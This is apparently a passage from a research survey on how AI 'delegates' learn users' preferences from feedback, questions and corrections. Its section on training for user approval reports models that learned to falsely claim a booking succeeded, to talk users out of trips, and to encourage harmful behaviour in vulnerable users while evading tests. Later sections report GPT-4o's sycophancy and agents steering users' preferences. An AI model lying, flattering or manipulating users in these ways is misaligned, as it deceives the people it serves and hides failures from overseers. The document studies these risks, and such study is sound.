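The AI judge often called a tie or chose the version that was still wrong. Revisions made with feedback changed more of the substance, while those made without it made more stylistic changes, which the judge seemed to favor. Judges also did worst on problems that models couldn't fix without help. If an AI judge can't detect the flaw that a user noticed, it won't rate a revision higher for fixing it.

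This is good evidence that feedback can help a model revise an answer, and that AI judges can miss the improvement. It doesn't settle whether feedback helps in training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models in the 2026 study, though they expect the result to carry over. They also used an AI model to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. It agreed well with human annotators on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the lower half of the table is much less certain than the upper half. Biased judging could explain why Liu's reward model scored the rewrites poorly. It less easily explains the gains on MT-Bench and losses on WildBench, since GPT-4 scored both with the same instructions. Perhaps the longer answers were harder to judge.

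Jin and colleagues found that feedback did help, but their method differed from that of Liu and colleagues in several ways. They filtered the data, trained on pairs, and told both the model and the judge about the user. Any of these might explain the different result.

The dispute is also mostly about general models. The 2026 study excluded complaints that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a user's remark that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. This removed about half the feedback, including much of what a delegate would need to learn. None of these studies trained a model on one person's replies and then asked that person to judge it, which researchers would have to do to find out whether training on such remarks works.

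### When training rewards flattery

A user's reaction shows whether they liked what they saw. A model trained to get good reactions may learn to serve the user better, but it may also learn to flatter them or hide its mistakes.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on conversations that had received a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one of their four settings, which is close to a delegate's work, a user asks for a booking, the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to react badly if the assistant mentions it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the model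 learned to give it.

The model could also single out vulnerable users. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about success and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

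The users were all simulated, and the researchers admit that some of their reactions were unrealistic. The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce when some users reward bad behaviour, but not how many real users do so.

A milder version happened in public in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well on standard tests. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI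 went ahead because early users seemed to like the model. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Later studies disagree about how much of models' flattery comes from people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues from theory that the preferences themselves are the source, so even a perfect reward model would pass the flattery on. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found only a slight average preference for answers that validated the user across three collections of comparisons, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at each stage of training and found that much of the flattery was already there after training on general text and example answers. Training on preferences often added little.

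These three studies concern labelled comparisons, and a delegate's user is in a different position from a paid judge. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the judge who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on judges in general. A delegate has a lot of information about its user. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained model.

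SDPO is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because it uses the user's reply as guidance for a better answer and doesn't directly reward the model when the reply is pleasant. But it relies on the model to interpret the reply. If a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and the copy of the model that sees this reply changes its answer to agree, training will teach the model the mistake. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish good guidance from an attempt to make the model misbehave. They suggest that the note accompanying the user's reply could also contain principles for interpreting it.

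Developers can catch some failures by checking facts outside the conversation. For example, if a delegate claims to have booked a flight, they can check whether the booking exists, however the user reacted. This check doesn't help if the delegate persuades the user not to fly, because there is no booking to look for, and the user may even thank it for the advice.

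## Asking questions to find what corrections miss

Corrections cover only situations the delegate has already faced, and each one usually follows a mistake that affects the user. If the user's biggest client asks for a Sunday meeting once a year, the delegate may get the first one wrong and then wait a year to apply what it learned.

Corrections can't undo some mistakes. If the delegate declines an investor's invitation, for example, a correction may come too late. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a language model classified only 0.8% of a large sample of agents' actions as irreversible. But the company's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer, and a delegate that handles someone's correspondence routinely sends emails.

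A delegate can fill some of these gaps by asking questions.

### What a question about the meeting can reveal

After "No, move it to the afternoon", the delegate in the four-option example assigned a 79% probability to the explanation that the user protects mornings. It assigned 11% to each of the other explanations, that the user dislikes the supplier or dislikes long meetings. This left 0.96 bits of uncertainty. The delegate could ask, "Would fifteen minutes with a colleague at 9:00 be all right?" A user who protects mornings would say no, and the other two users would say yes.

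The expected information gain of a question is the delegate's current uncertainty minus its average uncertainty after the answer. Here there is a 79% chance of a "no", which would leave no uncertainty, and a 21% chance of a "yes", which would leave two equally likely explanations, or 1 bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.21 bits, so the expected gain is 0.96 − 0.21 = 0.75 bits.

| Question | Who would say yes | Expected gain |
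|---|---|---|
| "Would fifteen minutes with a colleague at 9:00 be all right?" | Users who dislike the supplier or long meetings | 0.75 bits |
| "Would fifteen minutes with this supplier at 9:00 be all right?" | Users who dislike long meetings | 0.49 bits |
| "Shall I tell the supplier the new time?" | All three | 0 bits |

The correction itself provided about 0.62 bits, so a good question can reveal more than the correction that prompted it. But these figures assume that users always answer correctly. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper about robots that learn from people's choices, writes the gain in a form that allows for unreliable answers:

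gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

If users gave the wrong answer to the first question 20% of the time, its gain would fall from 0.75 bits to 0.19. The formula also rules out questions such as "14:00 or 14:05?" The delegate can't predict the answer, but the user has no preference, so the two uncertainties cancel out. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) shows that an older method without the second term, which ignored the person's uncertainty, had people choosing between robot movements they could hardly tell apart.

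### Whether the answer is worth the interruption

A question's information gain doesn't depend on whether the answer would change what the delegate does. Asking exactly why the user dislikes a supplier could provide a lot of information, but the answer is useless if the supplier never asks for another meeting.

It also leaves out the user's effort. *PACT* (2026) accounts for it by dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time but asks a question at every step scores 0.45, while one that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.60. This score is easy to calculate, but it treats all questions as equally tiresome and all mistakes as equally serious.

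*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) introduces REVOIR, a method that instead estimates how much the answer to a question would improve the assistant's action. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, and REVOIR weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, works out what the assistant would do after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. The assistant asks only if asking still comes out better than acting immediately. Acting can also be informative, because the user may correct the result.

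When one question would settle the matter, this amounts to the earlier rule of asking only if a mistake would do more harm, on average, than an interruption. Mistakes do less harm when they are easy to correct, so the delegate has less reason to ask about an internal meeting it can move than about a request from a client who won't ask again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with simulated users on ambiguous factual questions and on cooking tasks. On the factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini, methods that tried to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for about the same accuracy. When users could correct the answers, REVOIR was the only one of the methods tested on a smaller model that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. On the cooking tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions,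 and asked about a fifth as many questions. With ordinary reasoning set above low effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

### Letting a language model choose the questions

A simpler approach is to tell a language model to ask informative questions and let it choose them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. CLIPR, which asks targeted questions about unsettled features, later outperformed GATE on household tasks.

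Li and colleagues wanted a method that predicts a person's decisions well with little effort from that person. They gave 388 participants five minutes each to convey their views to GPT-4, then measured how well it predicted their answers to new cases in one of three domains.

| Domain | What the model had to predict | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Which online articles the person would like | 16 |
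| Moral reasoning | When the person thinks it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread | 28 |
| Email validation | Which email addresses the person thinks are well formed | 54 |

The last domain is about people's beliefs rather than their preferences, but it has many edge cases that they would struggle to list.

GPT-4 asked one of three types of question. It could invent an example for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether they enjoy reading about health, or an open-ended one, such as what their hobbies are and why they enjoy them. Other participants wrote a prompt describing what they wanted. For content recommendation only, two more groups labelled real articles, which the researchers picked either at random or to cover a variety of subjects.

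The researchers scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave an 80% chance that someone would like an article, the prediction scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers measured how much this score had improved after each minute and took the area under the resulting curve, so a method did better if it learned quickly. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how mentally demanding the process was.

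Open-ended questions worked better than written prompts for articles and email addresses, and better than labelled articles. For moral reasoning, they worked about as well as prompts. Participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no.

The advantage plausibly comes from preferences that people know about but don't mention. In the study's example, someone writes that they like science and dislike finance, and mentions reading a lot about tennis only when asked about hobbies. An open-ended question is less likely to uncover a preference that the person can't put into words, and an invented example might work better. The study had only 20 to 30 people per method in each domain and used a model from 2023, so it provides little evidence about which type of question is best.

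### Learning from other people what to ask

A delegate with a new user can also use what it knows about other people's preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called CAPE (Pep in an earlier version). CAPE relies on preferences tending to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too.

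CAPE first learns these correlations from complete preference profiles of many users. Its main version is a linear regression with about 12,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model has. For a new user, it keeps a probability distribution over a hidden variable summarising what kind of user they are. CAPE updates this distribution by Bayes' rule after each answer, which changes its predictions about every other preference. It can then choose the question with the highest expected information gain about this variable. If a user says they dislike a conversational tone, CAPE predicts that they probably want formality, and its next question is about formal definitions. For a user who likes a conversational tone, the next question is about humour.

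The researchers tested CAPE with simulated users who wanted problems explained in different ways. Each problem had 15 possible preferences to ask about, and users cared about only two to four on average, so most questions chosen at random would be wasted. CAPE could ask five questions. In the table, 0 is the score of an answer written without any information about preferences, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's full profile. "No questions" means the system assumed everyone had average preferences.

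| Problems | No questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Average | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

The reinforcement learning system was an 8-billion-parameter language model that received a reward only for the final answer. It needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to do equally well in mathematics and 7 times as many in medicine. On the other two sets, it did worse with 15 questions than CAPE did with one. It had largely learned a fixed list of questions, and in mathematics it asked every user the same ones.

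CAPE's advantage looks more modest next to the first column. Assuming that everyone is average beat reinforcement learning overall, and CAPE's five questions improved on that by only about five points. Most of the benefit came from the correlations, since choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user.

A calendar delegate would need similar profiles from many other people, and it would guess wrong about a user with an unusual combination of preferences. CAPE also chooses from a fixed list of preferences, so it can't discover one that nobody thought to include. Corrections can reveal such a preference, because a user can object to anything.

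Another option is to train the language model itself to be curious. CURIO, which Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, adds a reward after every turn of a conversation:

reward = probability of the user's true type after the turn − probability before it

A separate model estimates these probabilities from the conversation. In simulated lessons, a judging model rated CURIO's teacher as better adapted to the student than an ordinary teacher in 75% of comparisons. CURIO's teacher lost 60% of the comparisons on overall quality, but a version that used the logarithms of the probabilities beat the ordinary teacher on both measures.

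When Wan and colleagues rewarded the teacher for high accuracy at each turn instead of for improvement, the teacher dragged conversations out. When they rewarded certainty instead of accuracy, it pushed students to look like one type, and kept suggesting hands-on activities to a student who had asked for stories. The accuracy reward avoided this only because the researchers knew each simulated student's true type, which nobody knows for a real user.

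### Mixing questions with criticism of examples

People with tacit preferences find it easier to react to an example than to answer a general question, so it makes sense to combine the two. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It works as follows:

1. The system shows the user several different examples of an agent's behaviour, and the user says what is right or wrong with each.
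2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others they might consider.
3. The user says whether those features matter and why. If their view has changed, they can go back and revise their comments.
4. The system shows the example it is least sure how to judge, and the user comments on it.
5. The language model judges new behaviour with the whole conversation in its prompt.

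In the first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a game where agents pick apples in each other's orchards. In the second, nine people taught it how a self-driving car should choose between victims in an unavoidable accident. The researchers compared the system with a version that collected comments on examples but left out the reflective dialogue. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each person's labelled examples. The table shows how well each method predicted people's judgements. Random guessing would score 50%.

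| Method | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Comments only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue helped in both studies, though the evidence from the second is weaker because it had few participants. People disagreed more about respect than about the car, which may be why a network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance in the first study. In the second study, the networks beat the dialogue but needed more labels. The dialogue used four to six examples per person but took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend teaching a delegate one concept. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, so a current model might learn more from the same conversation.

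Some participants changed their definition of respect as they talked. They labelled the test examples afterwards, which may have favoured the system that prompted them to reflect.

A delegate could do something like the first two steps after a correction. The user has just criticised a real decision, so the delegate could ask, "Was it the hour, the supplier or the length?" As in the dialogue, this gives the user something specific to accept or reject, and it doesn't require a separate session.

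### Current agents ask too little

Agents often guess when they should ask. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests from a simulated phone user, along with a record of the user's past activity. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the record but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The best model, Claude Opus 5, asked for 44% of the details it could learn only from the user, and the others asked for 11–26%. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary. A separate clarification step could raise the success rate substantially, but it also led to more unnecessary questions.

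In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), another test with simulated users, agents asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably reasonable requests for confirmation, since agents asked most often when users wanted to review an action first. On tasks that involved finding information, agents asked about a missing requirement in 33 cases but went on to meet it in only 10 of them.

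Coding agents seem more willing to ask. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Its questions evidently didn't cover everything users later had to correct.

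### How questions affect later corrections

Asking a question can also make the user less likely to correct the delegate. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

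| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of this increase may be harmless, since the questions let the assistant match people's preferences and gave them less to object to. People pointed out the planted mistake 38% of the time without questions and 30% of the time with them, but that difference could also be due to chance. However, among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response whose mistake concerned a topic they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned another topic. They seem to have assumed the assistant had dealt with whatever it asked about. So if a delegate asks about mornings and then hears no complaints about its morning bookings, that silence is weaker evidence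 of approval than if it had not asked.

Users also have to imagine the situation a question describes. A user who is asked whether they would meet a client on a Sunday may picture a routine call and say no, but gladly accept when the client is about to sign a contract. A correction concerns a real decision, with all its relevant details, but it comes only after the delegate has decided.

A delegate can avoid part of this trade-off by asking when a real request arrives, instead of posing a hypothetical. For example, it might ask, "Your client wants to meet this Sunday about the contract. Shall I accept?" The user can then answer before any harm is done. This makes most sense for rare or irreversible decisions, where waiting for a correction does the most harm. For ordinary bookings that the user can easily move, the delegate could act on its best guess and ask its question right after a correction,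 when the user is already thinking about what went wrong.

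## When the conversation changes the preference

When a delegate asks, "Was it the hour, the supplier or the length?", it assumes that one of these bothered the user before it asked. The Boltzmann formula likewise treats every reply as the product of a reward function the user already has. But the user may have felt only a vague annoyance and said "the hour" because it came first. If they then start to value free mornings, the delegate's question has created that preference.

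*Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have fairly definite opinions about what they value, and that careful questions can reveal them. Psychologists have tested this mostly with gambles, where they can ask about the same preference in two ways and compare the answers.

### Two questions about the same bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 students choose between imaginary bets. Each pair contained a safe bet and a long shot worth about the same on average, such as these:

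| Bet | Win | Lose | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

After choosing the safe bet, students asked a higher price for the long shot 83% of the time. After choosing the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. If the same values lay behind both answers, they would have asked more for the bet they had chosen. Carelessness alone would not make one reversal so much more common than the other. Nor were the students indifferent, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

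Lichtenstein and Slovic think people answer the two questions by different methods. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds, but not far enough, so they put a high price on the $16 bet. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the safe bet's better odds.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 14 students who played for real money and answered each question three times. In 56% of the cases where students chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot. The researchers then tried to persuade 11 of them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed one only after seeing how someone could use their answers to take points from them without ever playing a bet, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic also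 transcribed one interview, with a student who had chosen the safe bet every time but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. He lost 149 points in one round of trading. He considered cutting the 550 to 399, "Just to make myself look rational", but said he would not really sell at that price.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic recounts how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen reasons why preference reversals might not matter to economics, including the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. They designed experiments to address these objections, but the reversals remained. Slovic concludes that when a decision is complex or unfamiliar, people often construct a preference on the spot, and that the way they are asked affects which one they construct.

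### How much is stable anyway

People can still have lasting preferences. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2012) argues that people build specific preferences out of more basic values. Those values may be steadier than any one answer. Even the student in the transcript chose the same bet three times and priced it at 400 points three times.

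His price for the long shot varied from 500 to 650 points but was always above 400. So he always priced the long shot higher, even though he always chose the other bet. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, an agent predicted people's new choices from their earlier ones. It might have done worse at predicting the prices the same people would put on the lotteries.

Hundreds of morning meetings give a user plenty of repetition and feedback, so their preference about mornings is probably stable enough to measure. But if an investor proposes breakfast on a day the user had set aside for writing, and the user has never had to weigh one against the other, they are more like the students with the bets.

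### Explaining a choice they did not make

A user who explains a correction may be wrong about the reason, like the subjects who named the wrong syllables in the experiments Polanyi cited. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by differences they thought they had noticed between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that people can observe what causes their judgements.

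In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. According to Wu's summary, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In later studies on moral and political attitudes, people noticed a third to a half of the swaps, so having a view beforehand helps people notice. The swaps could also change what people wanted. They altered which faces people preferred in later choices, and reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

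Wu tried the same trick on feedback for AI systems. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers, as paid judges do, and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that labeled it as their choice. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the "morning star" after the planet Venus. When the page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

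The 9% may understate how much people noticed. Pupil-size measurements in other research suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it, and some of Wu's participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice better than the answer in front of them. In all, 40% showed some form of awareness. But a delegate learns only from what people say, so an unspoken objection doesn't help it.

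The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page had no label or second answer to compare with, and the participants had no stake in the topics. People can have a real preference between two paragraphs and forget a minute later which one they chose. A user who asked for the afternoon would almost certainly notice if the delegate booked 9:00.

A user might not notice when a delegate misstates something they said in an earlier conversation. Suppose the delegate's notes wrongly record that the user dislikes a supplier, and the delegate asks, "You said you'd rather avoid them. Is it their manner?" The user may accept the premise and supply a reason. The delegate then has an explanation, in the user's own words, for a preference they never expressed. It would be safer to show the user their original message and ask what they meant.

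Simulated users would have the same problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this when they could still see their earlier reasoning. Without the reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most models also gave up their real preferences under open social pressure, at a median rate of 91% among the 13 models Wu could fairly compare.

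### Drafts and questions that move the answer

The delegate's first proposal probably affects the user's correction. A user who edits a booking starts from the proposed time, much as the students started from the amount they could win. If people also adjust too little when editing bookings, the same user might change 9:00 to 11:00 but 16:00 to 14:00. A delegate that always proposes early slots would conclude that its user likes late mornings. The gambling experiments didn't test calendars, but a delegate could check for this effect by varying its proposals when little is at stake.

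The preference a user expresses also depends on whether they have to choose between options or name an amount. Slovic describes an experiment in which 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer lives at a lower cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. A forced choice seems to favour whatever people consider most important. So a user who must choose between free mornings and an important client may pick the client every time, but might give quite a different impression if the delegate asked how many early meetings a month that client is worth.

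The best evidence on wording comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of short paths. There are at least two sensible ways to do this:

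partial return = points collected along the path

regret = sum over the moves of (best total still possible before the move − best total still possible if the vehicle makes that move)

A path that picks up coins while driving away from the destination can have the higher partial return but also the higher regret. The researchers asked each of three groups of nine people a different question about the same pairs of paths. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" caused a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" shifted answers slightly towards regret, but that could have been chance. Displaying either quantity beside the paths had a clearer effect, even though nobody told participants to use it. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers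 tried another wording to shift people towards a third standard, but it significantly shifted them towards regret instead.

Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so these changes were presumably in how people expressed their preferences, not in the preferences themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because developers can word questions to suit the assumptions of the algorithm that will learn from the answers. A calendar delegate could choose between asking "Was Tuesday's meeting all right?" and "Was I right to accept it?" If the meeting was tedious but won a client, the user would answer no to the first question and yes to the second. But nobody has taught the delegate's user a scoring rule, so the delegate can't tell whether its wording changed what the user wants or only how they describe it.

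### Helping people work out what they want

If people construct preferences anyway, it makes sense for a delegate to help them do it well. Saracay and colleagues argue that most agents assume the user is an expert who can answer any question about their own preferences. Someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that soles have different tread depths, and can't say which depth they want until someone explains why it matters.

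Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called CoShop to test whether agents provide this help. A language model plays 300 shoppers, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. Each shopper's target is the last item that the real person bought or rated highly, but the shopper usually doesn't know most of its details at first. As with the sweaters in the team's human study, the shopper forms some preferences only after an example or an explanation. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

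Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to help shoppers form them. GPT-5.2 scored 57% when its questions could reveal all of a shopper's preferences and 28% when they couldn't. The best result in any category was GPT-5.2's 56% for clothes. On average, none of the five models helped shoppers form more than 54% of their preferences. None volunteered technical explanations, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things shoppers had already made clear.

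GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example items with ones that mentioned every feature in the catalogue. However, a real shopper might not read a list of dozens of features. The models tested are also no longer among the strongest, so current ones may explain more.

CoShop has a more basic limitation as a test of constructed preferences. The target determines what the shopper will want on every feature, and a preference never changes once formed. If an agent explains tread depth, the shopper can only come to want the tread depth of the target boots. A salesman who talks a real customer into expensive boots has also helped them form a preference, but a CoShop agent can't steer the shopper this way, so the benchmark can't detect this kind of persuasion.

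### When help becomes steering

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models agents whose actions can change the reward function. In one example, an agent can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure is worth −100 points by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is then worth +100. The total over three exposures is +100. An agent that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him, although he would have refused at the start.

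Suppose two calendar users each asked to move the supplier's meeting because of a dentist's appointment, and were otherwise content with mornings. The first user's delegate shows them that they put off their writing on four of the last five days with a morning meeting, and adds that two clients can only meet early. The second user's delegate has learned that users with simple rules make fewer corrections, so whenever a meeting request arrives, it remarks on how tiring early meetings are. Both users end up with the rule "No meetings before noon" and say they are glad of it. The table applies five tests to the two cases.

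| Test | Delegate that shows the record | Delegate that keeps nudging |
|---|---|---|
| The user endorses the rule afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| The user would have endorsed it beforehand | Fails | Fails |
| The user would have adopted it without the delegate | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| All the preferences the user might come to have favour the result over inaction | Fails | Fails |
| The user endorses how they came to adopt it | Probably passes | Probably fails |

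A person's later endorsement of a changed preference is weak evidence, because the influence that changed the preference may also have produced the endorsement. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than holding her to the plan, and she ends up content to eat badly.

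Relying on the user's earlier preferences has the opposite fault, since it would stop the user from ever learning anything from the delegate. It doesn't even rule out harmful changes. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An agent that served his original ambition would make him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an agent that does nothing. That is useful for noticing that the delegate changed the user's mind, but a good teacher would count as influential too. They therefore propose a stricter condition, "unambiguous desirability". For every reward function r that the user could come to have,

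expected reward of the delegate's behaviour under r ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under r

If the rule leaves the earlier user one point worse off and the later user two points better off, it fails, even when the user adopted it after looking at an honest record. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing may be the only behaviour that passes. They compared eight objectives for an agent whose user's preferences can change, and found that each either permitted bad influence or was too cautious to be practical.

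The two delegates do differ in how the user came to the rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could cover changes in preference directly. A user might say in advance, "Point out patterns in my week, but don't try to talk me into anything." Slovic reports a similar idea from the philosopher Douglas MacLean. MacLean argued that a doctor who explains treatment options is already helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. Slovic adds that patient and doctor could weigh alternative reasons together until they have a rationale for acting.

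Reflection of this kind works only if the user knows what the delegate did. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can find good reasons for almost any preference they believe is theirs, so a fluent defence of the rule proves little. The user of the nagging delegate would need to know that it made its remarks to reduce corrections. Even the other delegate would be steering the user if it showed them the postponed writing but left out the clients who can only meet early. A delegate is a poor judge of its own conduct here, particularly if its training rewarded it for pleasing users.

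The delegate can at least record which preferences appeared only after it suggested them, along with what it said, and treat those preferences as provisional. If the user later turns down a 9:00 meeting before the delegate has commented on it, that is better evidence that they now want their mornings free, though it doesn't settle whether the delegate should have encouraged that preference.

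## How much of a person's decision policy can be recovered

After a year, the user rarely corrects the calendar delegate. It may have learned how they decide, or they may have stopped checking. Even a delegate that really has learned something could have learned any of these:

- how to predict the user's choices in familiar situations, such as another supplier asking for 9:00 on a Tuesday
- how to predict their choices in new situations, such as the first requests after they become a manager
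- the values behind those choices, which would let it tell when the user is making a mistake by their own standards

A delegate can recover a user's familiar choices most easily, because more data keeps improving its estimate of them. The user's values are the hardest to recover, and some uncertainty about them would remain even if the delegate could watch the user forever.

### What unlimited data leaves open

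Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions would still be possible if a learner had unlimited data of a given kind. They treat a source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. If two reward functions R and R′ produce the same observations, no amount of that data can separate them. Whether this matters depends on what the learner wants to work out, which we can call g(R). For a delegate, g(R) might be the best calendar under R. The ambiguity is harmless if

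f(R) = f(R′) implies g(R) = g(R′)

Suppose one reward function gives the user two points for finishing a report. Another pays one of those points early, when they reserve a morning for writing, and takes it back if they cancel the morning. The totals always come out the same, so both functions recommend the same calendar. The general form of this change, called potential shaping, is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

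where s is the current situation, a the action, s′ the next situation, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Φ can be almost any score for situations. The formula adds points when the user enters a situation and removes them when the user leaves it, so the best policy never changes.

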